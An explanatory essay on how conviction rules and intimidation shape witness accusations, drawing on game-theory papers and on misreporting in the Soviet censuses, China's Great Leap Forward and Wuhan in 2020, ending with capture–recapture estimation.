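How a wrongdoer behaves depends partly on how a judge will combine several accusations. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2021) describe a defendant who has an 80% chance of having committed each of two crimes, and a judge who convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 90%. A judge who considers the charges separately must acquit on both. But if the crimes are independent, the chance that the defendant committed neither is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance that he committed at least one is 96%. The same judge would convict a defendant who faced one charge and was 91% likely to be guilty of it, although that defendant is less likely to have committed a crime.

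Courts generally judge charges separately. *Aggregation and Law* gives the example of a civil plaintiff who can show a 40% chance that a vehicle was inherently dangerous and a 40% chance that the driver was negligent. If the two claims are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 64%, but courts don't let the plaintiff win by combining them. Employers often do combine complaints when deciding whether to dismiss someone, and some legal scholars have argued that courts should do so more often, because it would reduce mistakes and deter offenders.

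The 96% depends on the two crimes being independent. If the defendant would never commit both, a 96% chance of at least one crime could consist of two charges at 48% each. The 2020 version of the paper has a more extreme case, in which a defendant is certainly guilty of exactly one of three equally likely charges. A judge who combines the charges will convict whatever the standard of proof, while a judge who considers each separately will acquit even if the standard is only 50%.

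Keeping charges separate may also be difficult. *Evaluating the joinder effect among multiple complainants in criminal court* (2026) notes that the law often requires courts to evaluate each complainant independently even when several testify at one trial, but psychological research on context effects suggests that people's judgments of one complainant affect their judgments of another.

### One manager, two witnesses and a judge

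Pei and Strulovici ask what happens when the defendant knows in advance how the judge will decide. In their model, a person such as a manager has two opportunities to commit an offence. A different witness observes each opportunity and knows only whether that offence took place. The witnesses decide simultaneously whether to accuse the manager, and the judge then convicts or acquits. The manager gains a little from each offence and loses far more if convicted.

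Each witness's payoff is:

s × (θ − γca − ω) + (1 − s) × (−ca)

Here s is 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if the judge acquits, θ is 1 if this witness saw an offence and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if the witness accuses the manager and 0 otherwise. Witnesses like to see offenders convicted. The harm from accusing is c, which covers both retaliation and stigma. The witness bears all of it after an acquittal but only the fraction γ of it after a conviction. The last term, ω, is the witness's personal attitude to the manager, negative for someone with a grudge and positive for a friend.

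If the judge combines the charges and the penalty is large, one accusation can't be enough to convict. If it were, a second accusation would make the manager's guilt even more likely, so two accusations would lead to certain conviction, and the heavy penalty would deter the manager from offending. But then the judge would know that every accusation was false and would never convict, so the manager would offend after all. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one where the judge sometimes convicts when both witnesses accuse the manager, and never otherwise.

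In an invented example, accusing the manager lowers a witness's payoff by 0.1, or by 0.05 if the judge convicts. Witnesses' attitudes to the manager follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge requires an 80% chance of at least one offence to convict, and the penalty is about 104 times the gain from an offence. In equilibrium, the judge convicts 41% of the time after two accusations. Witnesses accuse the manager 31% of the time if they saw an offence and 16% of the time if they did not.

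The manager's chance of conviction is then 1.0% with no offences, 2.0% with one and 3.9% with two. The first offence adds about one percentage point of risk, and the gain from it is just enough to justify that risk. The second adds nearly two points, because the first has already made the other accusation more likely. A second offence is therefore not worth the risk, so the manager commits at most one.

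This restraint creates a negative correlation between what the witnesses saw. If one of them saw an offence, the other did not. But each still wants the other's company, because accusing the manager alone means bearing the full cost for no result. A witness will accuse the manager if:

θ − ω > c × (1/(qP) − (1 − γ))

P is the witness's estimate of the chance that the other witness will also make an accusation, and q is the 41%. A witness who saw an offence knows that the other saw nothing and puts P at 16%. The right side is then 1.5. Seeing the offence contributes 1, so the witness speaks only if a grudge adds another 0.5. A witness who saw nothing thinks there is about an even chance that the other saw an offence, so puts P at 23%. The right side is then 1.0, and a grudge of that size is enough for a false accusation.

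Seeing an offence lowers the grudge a witness needs to make an accusation only from 1.0 to 0.5. If both witnesses had expected the same amount of support from other accusers, seeing an offence would have lowered the required grudge to zero, and 50% of those who saw one would have spoken instead of 31%. The likelihood ratio of an accusation for the offence the accuser observed would then have been 3.2 instead of 1.9.

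The two accusations together also have a ratio of 1.9 for the claim that the manager did something wrong, because at most one can be true. In the base case, where every witness saw the same wrong, two accusations had a ratio of 144.

The manager offends 67% of the time in this example, a figure that is not a forecast for real workplaces. If offences were rarer, two such weak accusations would no longer meet the judge's 80% standard, so the judge would acquit everyone and offending would become worthwhile again. Pei and Strulovici find that as the penalty grows relative to the gain, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and the frequency of offending rises towards the judge's standard. A judge who lowered the standard to 10% would keep offending below 10%, but 90% of the people convicted would be innocent.

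### When each accusation adds the same risk

The alternative is to make the chance of conviction linear in the number of accusations, so that two accusations carry twice the risk of one. A second offence then adds the same risk as the first, and the manager has no reason to avoid or prefer committing both. A witness who sees an offence therefore learns nothing about whether the other witness saw one. The pressure to coordinate no longer discourages witnesses who saw an offence more than it discourages those who did not.

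Pei and Strulovici show that when a judge treats charges separately, the odds of conviction rise linearly with the number of accusations. An accusation about one offence doesn't make a separate, uncorrelated offence more likely, so a second accuser can't push the first charge over the threshold for conviction.

The table compares the two rules using the same penalty, costs and attitudes as before. In both columns, 20% of the people the judge convicts are innocent.

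| | Both must accuse | Each accusation adds equal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A witness who saw an offence makes an accusation | 31% | 21% |
| A witness who saw nothing makes an accusation | 16% | 4% |
| Likelihood ratio of an accusation | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Chance of at least one offence | 67% | 51% |
| Chance of two offences | 0% | 9% |
| Average number of offences | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Fewer witnesses speak under the linear rule, but their accusations are much more informative. An innocent manager is also less likely to be convicted (0.4% instead of 1.0%). However, some managers commit both offences under this rule, which never happens when conviction requires accusations from both witnesses.

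Theorem 1 in the 2021 draft is about this trade-off. It asks which rule gives the fewest offences on average if no more than a share π of convictions may fall on people who did nothing. When the penalty is very large, the linear rule is better if:

R > 1 + (1 − π) / (2π)

R measures the witnesses' honesty and rises as false accusers become rarer. If up to 20% of convictions can be wrongful, the linear rule is better than requiring both accusations only when R exceeds 3. If the limit is 10%, R has to exceed 5.5. The invented example follows the same pattern. With a 10% limit, the average number of offences is 0.83 if both witnesses must accuse and 0.88 under the linear rule, so the ranking in the table reverses.

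The stricter limit favours the rule with the less informative accusations because, in this model, a judge can be nearly certain that those convicted are guilty only if guilt is common to begin with. Offending is then frequent under either rule, so preventing second offences matters more than getting better information.

One part of this result differs between versions of the paper. In the 2021 draft, the likelihood ratio of an accusation under the linear rule approaches R as the penalty grows, but in the appendix to Pei and Strulovici (2024), *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?*, it rises without limit. This is probably because the 2021 draft lets the loss from accusing vary, so some witnesses lose almost nothing by speaking. When convictions are rare, those still willing to speak are mainly these witnesses, some of whom have only mild grudges.

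The 2024 appendix assumes that speaking harms every witness equally, so only people who badly want a conviction still speak. Seeing an offence then raises the chance that a person makes an accusation by a larger factor. On a standard bell curve, for example, about three times as many people lie above 0 as above 1, but 17 times as many lie above 2 as above 3. If accusations become this informative, a large enough penalty would make the linear rule better under any fixed limit on wrongful convictions. The trade-off in Theorem 1 therefore seems to depend on an assumption about which witnesses are still willing to speak.

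The case against combining charges remains after these revisions. In the 2024 appendix, the likelihood ratio still falls to 1 when both witnesses must make an accusation. Strulovici says on his academic page that the paper shows that punishing people based on their overall probability of guilt can make witness reports much less informative and offenders more common.

### More witnesses and lighter penalties

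Adding witnesses doesn't solve the problem. In the 2020 version, Pei and Strulovici allow any number of opportunities to offend, each with its own witness. If the judge combines the charges and the penalty is large enough, conviction requires an accusation from every witness, and the manager again commits at most one offence. At most one of five accusations would then be true, and the five together would have the same likelihood ratio as that one.

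The ratio also shrinks as the group grows, so the reports from a large group together contain less information than those from a small one, and offences become more frequent. Each witness meanwhile becomes *more* likely to make an accusation, so a listener who counts accusers would be wrong to feel more confident as their number rises. This also rules out the more familiar explanation that people in large groups leave the risk of reporting to others, because each witness would then report less often.

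A lighter penalty can help where an organisation can't avoid combining complaints. Pei and Strulovici list this remedy in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019) and explain how it works in the 2020 version. With an intermediate penalty, a single accusation can be enough for conviction, and a second accusation adds less to the risk of conviction than the first. Someone who has offended once therefore has more reason to offend again. Because offences cluster in this way, a witness who has seen one expects others to come forward too, and is more willing to speak. Fewer people offend, but those who do commit more offences each.

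An employer might find that hard to accept, even if the total falls. It also gives us reason to doubt that harsher punishment always protects victims. If dismissal is the only penalty for harassment, a manager may insist on several complainants before imposing it, and each victim then has to guess whether there are others.

### An inspection can expose the witness

In the models so far, witnesses risk retaliation for accusations that everyone can see. Many real complaints are confidential, but the response to them may be visible. If a regulator inspects a workplace only after a complaint, the manager can infer from an inspection that somebody complained. If records were falsified and only one employee could have known, the manager can also work out who complained.

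Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, modeled this problem with an authority, a possible wrongdoer and one potential witness. The wrongdoer sees whether the authority intervenes but not what the witness reported, and can threaten to retaliate after an intervention. The paper's main conclusion is that the wrongdoer can easily stop reports if the authority responds very closely to them. A successful policy has to garble the information by sometimes intervening even when nobody has complained.

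Unprompted inspections help by making the threat harder to maintain. A manager who has threatened to dismiss the witness after any inspection must do so even when the witness has kept quiet, or nobody will believe the next threat. Acting on only some complaints is not enough, because if inspections happen only after complaints, each one still proves that someone complained.

In an invented example, a manager gains 20 by falsifying records. A guilty manager loses 40 if inspected, while an honest one loses nothing. Dismissing the witness would lose the manager 60. As in the decision rule used earlier, the witness values a correction at 100 and would lose 200 by being dismissed, so the witness always stays silent if the manager threatens dismissal and reports otherwise.

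| Chance of inspection without a report | Chance with a report | Manager's expected cost with a threat | Manager's expected cost without one | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0 | 32 | Misconduct, no complaint |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 4 | Misconduct, complaint |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | 16 | Misconduct, complaint |
| 40% | 80% | 40 | 32 | No misconduct, no complaint |
| 5% | 80% | 5 | 32 | Misconduct, no complaint |

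In the first row, the manager loses nothing by making the threat because they never have to carry it out. The regulator would act on 80% of complaints but never receives one. In the last two rows, the regulator is equally responsive and would receive no complaints in either case, though the manager is honest in one and falsifies records in the other. The number of complaints alone therefore can't show whether there is little misconduct or the threat is working.

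With these costs, the wrongdoer gains from silencing the witness only if a report makes an inspection more than 2.5 times as likely. That ratio determines whether complaints arrive, while the gain from misconduct depends on how often inspections take place, so a regulator can change one without changing the other. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first getting witnesses to complain, then scaling up enforcement while keeping constant how much an intervention reveals. In the table, this means starting with inspection probabilities of 5% without a report and 10% with one, then raising them to 40% and 80%, which keeps the ratio at 2.

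A regulator might be tempted to start at 5% and 10%, then respond to a wave of complaints by acting on 80% of them without increasing unprompted inspections. The manager would then go back to threats and complaints would stop, as in the last row, which the regulator could easily mistake for success. If the ratio had stayed at 2, the manager would have had no new reason to silence anyone, so a fall in complaints would have been much better evidence of a fall in misconduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove more generally that an authority can put bounds on the amount of misconduct using only reports it can't verify, even when some witnesses have reasons to lie.

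By the same calculation, threatening fifty witnesses costs a manager no more than threatening one if inspections follow only from complaints. If inspections also occur unprompted, a manager who has threatened five people must dismiss all five after each inspection, at a cost of 300. Silencing them is then worthwhile only if a report makes an inspection more than 8.5 times as likely, so the regulator can let inspections depend much more on complaints without exposing anyone.

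Under this policy, keeping the manager honest in the fourth row requires the regulator to inspect 40% of the time when nobody has complained, which is expensive. Prompted and unprompted inspections also have to look alike, because an inspector who walks straight to the drawer with the falsified records reveals who the witness is. Garbled surveys, which add random noise to individual answers, protect people by the same principle and are usually cheaper than extra inspections.

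### Threats that may be empty

Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that a wrongdoer can make a threat the witness believes. O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010), in *Witness Intimidation*, study criminal cases in which the criminal does not know whether a threat will stop the witness from testifying, and the witness does not know whether the criminal will carry it out. They use this set-up to ask how changes such as more effective prosecution and witness protection affect the amount of intimidation.

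Better prosecution can raise or lower the conviction rate. In another invented example, a case depends on one witness, who would testify with probability 0.6 if left alone and 0.2 after a threat. A conviction is a loss of 100 to the criminal, and making the threat is a loss of 20, since it is itself a crime and the witness may have recorded it. If prosecutors win 30% of cases in which the witness testifies, the threat reduces the criminal's expected loss from conviction by only 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12, so the criminal does not make it, and the conviction rate is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. If prosecutors improve and win 80% of such cases, the threat reduces that expected loss by 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32, so the criminal makes it, and the conviction rate falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.

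But a witness may be braver if testifying is likely to put the criminal in prison. If the chance of testifying after a threat rises to 0.4 for this reason, the threat saves the criminal only 16, so he doesn't make the threat, and the conviction rate rises to 48%. The outcome depends on how much safer a conviction makes the witness, which γ measures in Pei and Strulovici's model. A witness can still be in danger after a gang member loses at trial if his friends remain free, or after a manager loses if his allies still run the department.

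A lack of known threats is therefore poor evidence that witnesses feel safe. In the example, the criminal makes no threat when prosecution is weak, and the witness still stays silent 40% of the time. Criminals with fearsome reputations may need to make fewer threats than others.

### How far the assumptions hold

Pei and Strulovici's prediction that offenders limit themselves to one offence is hard to reconcile with the many allegations against Jerry Sandusky and Bill Cosby. The model implies that such men would have stopped at one victim if they had feared that two accusers would lead to a conviction. They may have acted on impulse, or thought that nobody would believe their accusers, however many came forward.

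Pei and Strulovici partly anticipate this objection. They point out that equilibrium analysis assumes people have correct expectations, and that abusers before #MeToo probably underestimated how much accusations could harm them. On this view, the model describes how offenders may behave once they understand that risk, not how they behaved before. This defence is reasonable, but it makes past cases nearly useless for testing the theory.

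This account of witnesses is almost the opposite of Lee and Suen's, in which victims are more willing than liars to speak first. Lee and Suen take the chance of a second victim as given, whereas Pei and Strulovici let the offender choose whether there is one. Lee and Suen's account probably fits a compulsive offender better. But a calculating executive who knows that the company acts only on a second complaint may stop at one victim, in which case guilt would produce only one accusation.

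Some of the other assumptions matter less than they seem to. The 2020 version also includes managers who would never offend because they gain nothing from it. If they are common enough, the other managers sometimes commit two offences, but the witnesses' observations are still negatively correlated. Letting witnesses report one after another doesn't remove the problem either, because nobody wants to be the first accuser, and a later witness may not know how many accusations the judge requires.

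Matters get worse when witnesses care about each other. A witness who saw nothing suspects that the other may have been harmed, and so has more reason to make an accusation. A witness who saw an offence has no such extra reason, since the other must have been spared. If the witnesses can talk beforehand, they coordinate better, but their matching accusations become less informative.

Physical evidence would change the conclusions much more. In the invented example with two required accusers, one accusation brings the probability of an offence to 74%, just short of the judge's standard. A document that is five times as likely to exist if the manager offended would raise it to 93%. A witness who knew that such a document existed would no longer need a second accuser. The models therefore fit harassment, verbal threats and private instructions better than fraud that leaves records.

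The argument that one accusation can't be enough also requires the penalty to be far larger than the wrongdoer's gain. That is plausible for a manager who risks prison for a moment's gratification, but less so for a trader who could make millions and expects at worst to lose the job.

All of these models also assume an honest judge or regulator. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* drops that assumption and studies a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused. In his model, a powerful person who wants a conviction can control the judges, so a unanimous vote is a sign that someone has done so. The same suspicion can apply to unanimous witnesses, since a manager who can frighten ten employees into silence might also be able to frighten them into accusing an eleventh.

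There is little direct evidence for the equilibrium itself. In support of their assumptions, Pei and Strulovici cite a 2016 survey of US federal employees in which 21% of women and 8.7% of men reported some form of sexual harassment, but few of them filed charges. Only 16% of charges filed in 2017 ended in the complainant's favour. These figures are consistent with their model, but equally consistent with simple fear or disbelief. A better test would compare organisations that act on one complaint with similar ones that wait for two, and measure harassment separately from complaints. If the theory is right, the organisations that wait will have fewer repeat offenders but less reliable accusations.

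## When fear produces agreement instead of silence: three historical cases

A frightened employee can keep quiet, but a provincial official who must report a harvest figure to the capital can't leave the form blank. When silence is an offence, a frightened witness has to say something, and the safest answer is usually the one the superior wants to hear. This is preference falsification applied to facts instead of opinions. If every official reports to the same superior, their answers will tend to match whether or not they are true.

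In an invented example, a ruler asks officials in 22 provinces whether the harvest was good. An unafraid official says yes with probability 0.9 if it was good and 0.2 if it was bad, so each yes has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A frightened official, who could be ruined for reporting bad news, says yes with probability 0.99 if it was good and 0.95 if it was bad, a ratio of only 1.04. If all 22 officials are frightened and all say yes, the odds of a good harvest rise about 2.5 times, less than they would after one yes from an unafraid official. A single no from a frightened official is stronger evidence than those 22 yeses, because it multiplies the odds of a bad harvest by 5.

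Fear here weakens the evidence from reports, whereas in the earlier calculations with shared fear, where witnesses could stay silent, it mainly weakened the evidence from silence. The ruler's one clue that the officials are afraid is their unanimity. Even after a good harvest, 22 unafraid officials would all say yes only about 10% of the time, because at least one usually has a bad year or misjudges the harvest. Frightened officials would all say yes 80% of the time.

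### The Soviet censuses of 1937 and 1939

In January 1934, three years before the census of January 1937, Stalin told a party congress that the Soviet Union had 168 million people. The statisticians' own estimate for the same date was about 160.5 million (Tolts 2001, *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*). One of them, Mikhail Kurman, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin had added about 8 million himself, and had told the head of the statistical administration that he, Stalin, knew which figure to give. In 1935 Stalin claimed that the population was growing by about 3 million a year. If both claims had been true, the 1937 census should have found roughly 177 million people.

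The 1937 Soviet census counted 162,003,225 people. Ivan Kraval', the head of the statistical administration, gave Stalin that total in his *Report on the Census* (1937) and added loyal explanations. He blamed the gap between the count and the expected population on badly kept registers of births and deaths, and pointed out that the population was growing faster than Britain's or Germany's. For Kazakhstan, rural Ukraine and other farming regions with poor figures, he mentioned the expulsion of kulaks (peasants whom the state classed as rich) and their resistance to collective farming. According to Tolts, recent estimates put the human losses from forced collectivisation and the famine of 1932–33 at about 7 million.

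The explanations did not save him. Von Geldern's *The Lost Census* recounts that on 26 September 1937 the newspaper *Pravda* printed a government statement that the census had involved "crude violations of the principles of statistical science". The government kept the results secret. Between 1937 and 1939 it executed three successive heads of the statistical administration and arrested many of their colleagues. The Great Terror was killing officials throughout the government at the time, so the census may not explain all these deaths. But any statistician who read *Pravda* knew what the authorities had found wrong with the count. Foreigners noticed too, and *Time* wrote of the "disappearance" of the people who had prepared the figures.

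New staff held another census in January 1939. statmuseum.ru's *Censuses on the brink of the War* says that preliminary results reached Stalin on 10 February, and that the new head, Ivan Sautin, estimated the population at 167.3 million in his final note. On 10 March Stalin told a party congress that the population was 170 million, and the official result was 170,557,093. Tolts wrote in 2001 that Stalin must have announced his figure before the results came in. That is hard to reconcile with the February date, but on either account the published total agreed with the speech.

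Demographers now know much about how officials reached the total for the 1939 Soviet census. Tolts describes several steps in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census*. Officials added people from "control forms", which were supposed to catch anyone the census takers had missed, and many of these additions were probably unjustified. They then added another 1% to the whole country for a supposed undercount. They also sent the census forms of 758,743 people from Russia to Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Tolts inferred that these people were prisoners in labour camps, and other specialists have accepted this. The transfer left the national total unchanged but hid both the concentration of prisoners in the camps and some of the population loss in the two republics. The prisoners reassigned to Kazakhstan made up 6.1% of its official population.

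Later estimates of the true 1939 population range from 167.6 to 168.9 million, so the official figure was 1.7 to 3 million too high. The lowest estimate, by the demographer Andrei Volkov, is supported by the suppressed census, which counted 162 million people. Demographers have calculated that births exceeded deaths by 5.4 to 6 million in 1937 and 1938, which would have brought the population to between 167.4 and 168 million. The two censuses therefore roughly agree once the additions to the official figure are removed.

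A small group at the top therefore carried out the best-documented falsification. The people doing the counting were also under pressure, with orders to find as many residents as possible. Their instructions allowed them to count a person at both addresses if that person had spent the night with relatives across town. Tolts thinks this led to double counting but says he doesn't know how to measure it.

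One witness had described part of the fraud long before the archives opened. In 1951 a former head of a regional statistical office, who had reached the West after the war and wrote as "P. Galin", reported that officials had used the control forms to inflate the total. Another émigré, the economist Vasily Marchenko, replied that falsifying the basic results of a census was so complicated and risky that even Soviet statisticians had to refrain from it. Most specialists sided with Marchenko until the late 1980s. His argument was sensible, but he had considered only the risk of falsifying a census, and after 1937 it was also very dangerous to publish an accurate one.

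The habit continued after Stalin's death. In 1967 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced that life expectancy in the country had reached 70 years. Official tables normally covered two years, and for 1969–70 and 1970–71 they would have given 69.3 and 69.4. Tolts found that the statistical administration instead published a figure for one unusual twelve-month period, from mid-1970 to mid-1971, which came to 70. It later issued a four-year table that gave 69.50, which also rounds to 70.

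### China's harvests, 1958 to 1960

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and transform its farming within a few years. The famine that followed killed at least 16 million people, and by some estimates as many as 45 million. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) compares the grain harvests that 22 provinces claimed for 1958 with later figures and finds that all 22 had exaggerated.

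| Province | Claimed (million tonnes) | Later figure (million tonnes) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |
| All 22 provinces | 417 | 186 | 125% |

Claims for individual fields were more exaggerated. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan announced a wheat yield equivalent to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September the record claim had reached 64 tonnes. Guangdong claimed a rice yield of about 450 tonnes per hectare, far more than a rice field can produce.

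The people sending these figures often had more accurate ones. Xue Muqiao, a former director of the national statistics bureau, recalled advising provincial statisticians to report whatever would please their local leaders, but to keep the genuine data in case the central government ever asked for it. The central government had few other ways to learn the true figures. It had closed the private grain markets, so a shortage could not show up in prices. Newspapers were celebrating record harvests, and local officials staged national leaders' inspection tours of the countryside.

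The most famous punishment came in the summer of 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the Leap and the widespread false reporting of yields, though he did not mention famine. Mao purged him, and the party then launched a national campaign against "right opportunists", so officials all over the country learned what had happened to Peng and why.

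Fan and colleagues believe that Peng's fate frightened local officials into reporting high yields while output fell. The harvest dropped by 15% in 1959, but the state took more grain than the year before. In 1960 some officials admitted modest declines, but none volunteered that people were starving on a massive scale.

It is hard to blame Lushan for the exaggeration, which peaked a year earlier. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates that the national figure was 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959, the year of the purge. The party leadership had just cut the official figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 to 250 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million. This evidence shows, at most, that Peng's fall slowed a correction that had already begun.

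Officials had other punishments to remember, however. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, then punished those who had offered it. By the end of this Anti-Rightist Campaign in 1958, the party had branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", and disagreement with its grain policy was one of the main grounds. In early 1958 Mao also forced two of his most senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, to confess to excessive caution about the economy. Several provincial leaders, including the leader of Henan, lost their posts for the same fault.

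He and Wu tested the effect of the Anti-Rightist Campaign using records of the number of victims in about 1,400 counties. In counties with more victims, officials were more likely to exaggerate harvests, exaggerated them by more, and took more grain. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to leave its people with less than a subsistence ration. The model's predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand people in the first county and 26 in the second. Counties with more victims had not diverged from the others before 1957, which makes it less likely that earlier differences explain these results.

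These effects are small compared with the exaggeration in the table, but a comparison between counties can't measure the effect of fear common to all of them. If officials everywhere had read about the same purge, no county could serve as a control group. The data also come from local histories whose compilers often left out the victims of state violence.

### Fear or ambition

Officials also exaggerated because they wanted promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces governed by full members of the party's Central Committee with those governed by alternate members, who had more to gain from the next promotion. The alternates' provinces took about 3% more excess grain and had about one more death per thousand people.

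In a 2023 *Expression of Concern*, the American Political Science Review warned that possible errors in the article make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, used a different method and found a gap three times as large between officials who ranked just above and just below the line for full membership. But Kung was one of the original article's two authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

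Ambition plausibly still played a part. Frightened officials only need to match their neighbours, but in the race for record wheat yields they seem to have been trying to outdo them. Fan and colleagues also note that Mao promoted enthusiasts, such as Ke Qingshi, while punishing doubters.

Whether officials acted more from ambition or fear makes little difference to someone trying to learn about the harvest. Mao controlled both promotions and purges, so both motives gave officials reason to send him the same figures. The distinction matters more for finding a remedy, because a guarantee against punishment would not have restrained ambitious officials.

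### Wuhan in January 2020

On 30 December 2019, Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report on a patient with pneumonia. She circled the words "SARS coronavirus" and sent a photograph of the report to another doctor. The image reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who warned his former classmates in a private chat group.

On 1 January Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak, and state television repeated the announcement nationwide. On 3 January the police made Li sign a statement that he had made false claims and disturbed social order. People often describe him as one of the eight, but it is uncertain whether he was, because his reprimand came two days after the announcement.

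Ai described her own treatment in a March 2020 interview with the Chinese magazine *Renwu*. The interview soon disappeared from the Chinese internet. In it, she said that hospital officials gave her the harshest reprimand she had ever received and ordered her to tell the 200 or so people in her department, one by one, not to discuss the disease. She also said that when a nurse there fell ill, the hospital had the wording of the diagnosis changed from suspected viral pneumonia to scattered infection in both lungs.

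The city's public bulletins were reassuring. They gave 59 suspected cases on 5 January and 41 confirmed ones on 11 January, then reported no new cases for most of the following week. They also said that no medical staff had caught the disease. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist leading a national team, announced on television that the virus was passing between people and that 14 medical workers had caught it. Three days later the government closed off the city.

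Later records show that the count was incomplete. In February 2020 China's Center for Disease Control reported that 757 people with confirmed infections, mostly in Wuhan's province, had fallen ill by 10 January. Li died of the disease on 7 February. In March a national investigation found the police reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised to his family.

The announcement, Li's statement and the bulletins are documented. The account of events inside the hospital comes mainly from Ai, though she had little to gain by giving it. The claim that fear kept the count low is an inference. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of a national reporting system designed after the 2003 SARS outbreak to prevent such omissions. The hospitals may have deferred out of fear or simply out of obedience.

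The count was also low for technical reasons. Test kits reached the city only in mid-January, and the early criteria for a confirmed case were narrow. Doctors could not have confirmed all 757 cases by 10 January even if they had not been afraid. But a lack of test kits does not explain why officials stopped doctors from warning one another, or why a hospital would reword a nurse's diagnosis.

The first good estimate of the number of infections in Wuhan came from people whom the city's officials could not reprimand. By 17 January, doctors in Thailand and Japan had found three infected travellers from Wuhan. The city's airport served about 19 million people, of whom about 3,300 flew abroad each day, so researchers at Imperial College London calculated that each person had about a 1 in 575 chance of leaving the country over ten days. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 in Wuhan,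 with a wide margin of error, while the official count for the same date was 41.

### How far the rulers were deceived

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a problem he called the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler frightens people into obeying, the less he can learn from what they tell him, because his enemies profess the same loyalty as his supporters. He loses the information he needs to govern, including any reliable sign of how secure he is.

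Stalin largely avoided this problem with the census. He was told that the population was 162 million in 1937 and about 167 million in 1939, while everyone else was given the inflated total. He may still have been misled a little in 1939 if frightened census takers counted some people twice.

Mao seems to have been deceived much more. To find out what Beijing knew, Fan and colleagues studied how it moved grain. For every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell below normal, the central government took about 28 tonnes less from it in 1954 and 29 tonnes less in 1956. In 1959 and 1960 it made no significant reduction. Provincial officials returned about 15 extra tonnes to the villages for every 100 tonnes lost in 1959, and 11 in 1960. They evidently knew about the shortage, but the central government acted as though it did not.

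A government can also know about a famine and choose not to act. Fan and colleagues reply that in 1959 China exported a record 4.2 million tonnes of grain and cut the area sown with grain by about 10%. A ruthless government might export food during a famine to earn money, but it would have no obvious reason to plant less. This is good evidence that Mao believed in the surplus of 1958. It is weaker evidence about 1960, when most of the deaths occurred. Beijing also had some warning, because a few local officials reported shortages in 1959. The centre told them to solve the problem themselves, and some months later they reported that they had.

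Mao's government tried to correct for exaggerated harvest reports, but did not correct enough. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier responsible for agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, guaranteeing at least 375 million, when the true figure was about 200 million. In theory, though, a ruler should be able to allow for flattery. Fan and colleagues discuss a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which employees slant their reports towards what their supervisor already thinks. The supervisor loses information but avoids systematic errors by expecting the slant and correcting for it.

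Even a correct average discount would have produced large errors for individual provinces. The 22 provinces in the table claimed about 2.25 times their real output. If Beijing had divided every claim by 2.25, it would have credited Shandong with 22 million tonnes instead of its actual 12 million, and Jilin with 2.7 million instead of 5.3 million. It would then have taken far too much grain from Shandong, where officials had lied most, and the province's farmers would have gone hungry.

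In Wuhan, it is less clear that national leaders were deceived for long. The Associated Press obtained documents showing that on 14 January the head of China's National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the situation was severe and that the virus might be spreading between people. The public heard this six days later. Wuhan's mayor said on television that he could not release such information without authorisation. Local officials may have misled Beijing in the first days of January, but after the 14th the delay looks more like secrecy at the national level.

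A report from one more province would not have helped Mao, because its officials would have feared and wanted the same things as those in the other 22. He began to learn the extent of the famine in October 1960, when he heard about a disaster in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died and local leaders had tried to stop refugees from leaving. He then asked his own security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan in early 1961 and came back convinced that the harvest figures were false. That year China imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain.

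## Finding out what fear has hidden

Mao learned about the famine from people outside the hierarchy that had misreported it, but investigators often have no such outsiders to send. The only people who know what happened may be frightened. Investigators can sometimes still estimate how many of these people there are by comparing incomplete lists of victims, or by adding random noise to answers so that a true answer is safer to give.

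### Estimating a total from incomplete lists

Suppose that two organisations each collect victims' names without consulting one another. If the first list has n1 names, the second has n2, and m names appear on both, the estimated total is:

n1 × n2 / m

Researchers can use the second list to estimate how complete the first is. If 30% of the names on the second list also appear on the first, the first list probably includes about 30% of all victims. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture because biologists count animals in much the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch is marked.

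If 1,000 victims each have a 30% chance of appearing on each list, each list will have about 300 names, and about 90 will be on both. The estimate is then 300 × 300 / 90 = 1,000. The lists together name only 510 people, so the estimate includes 490 whom neither organisation heard about.

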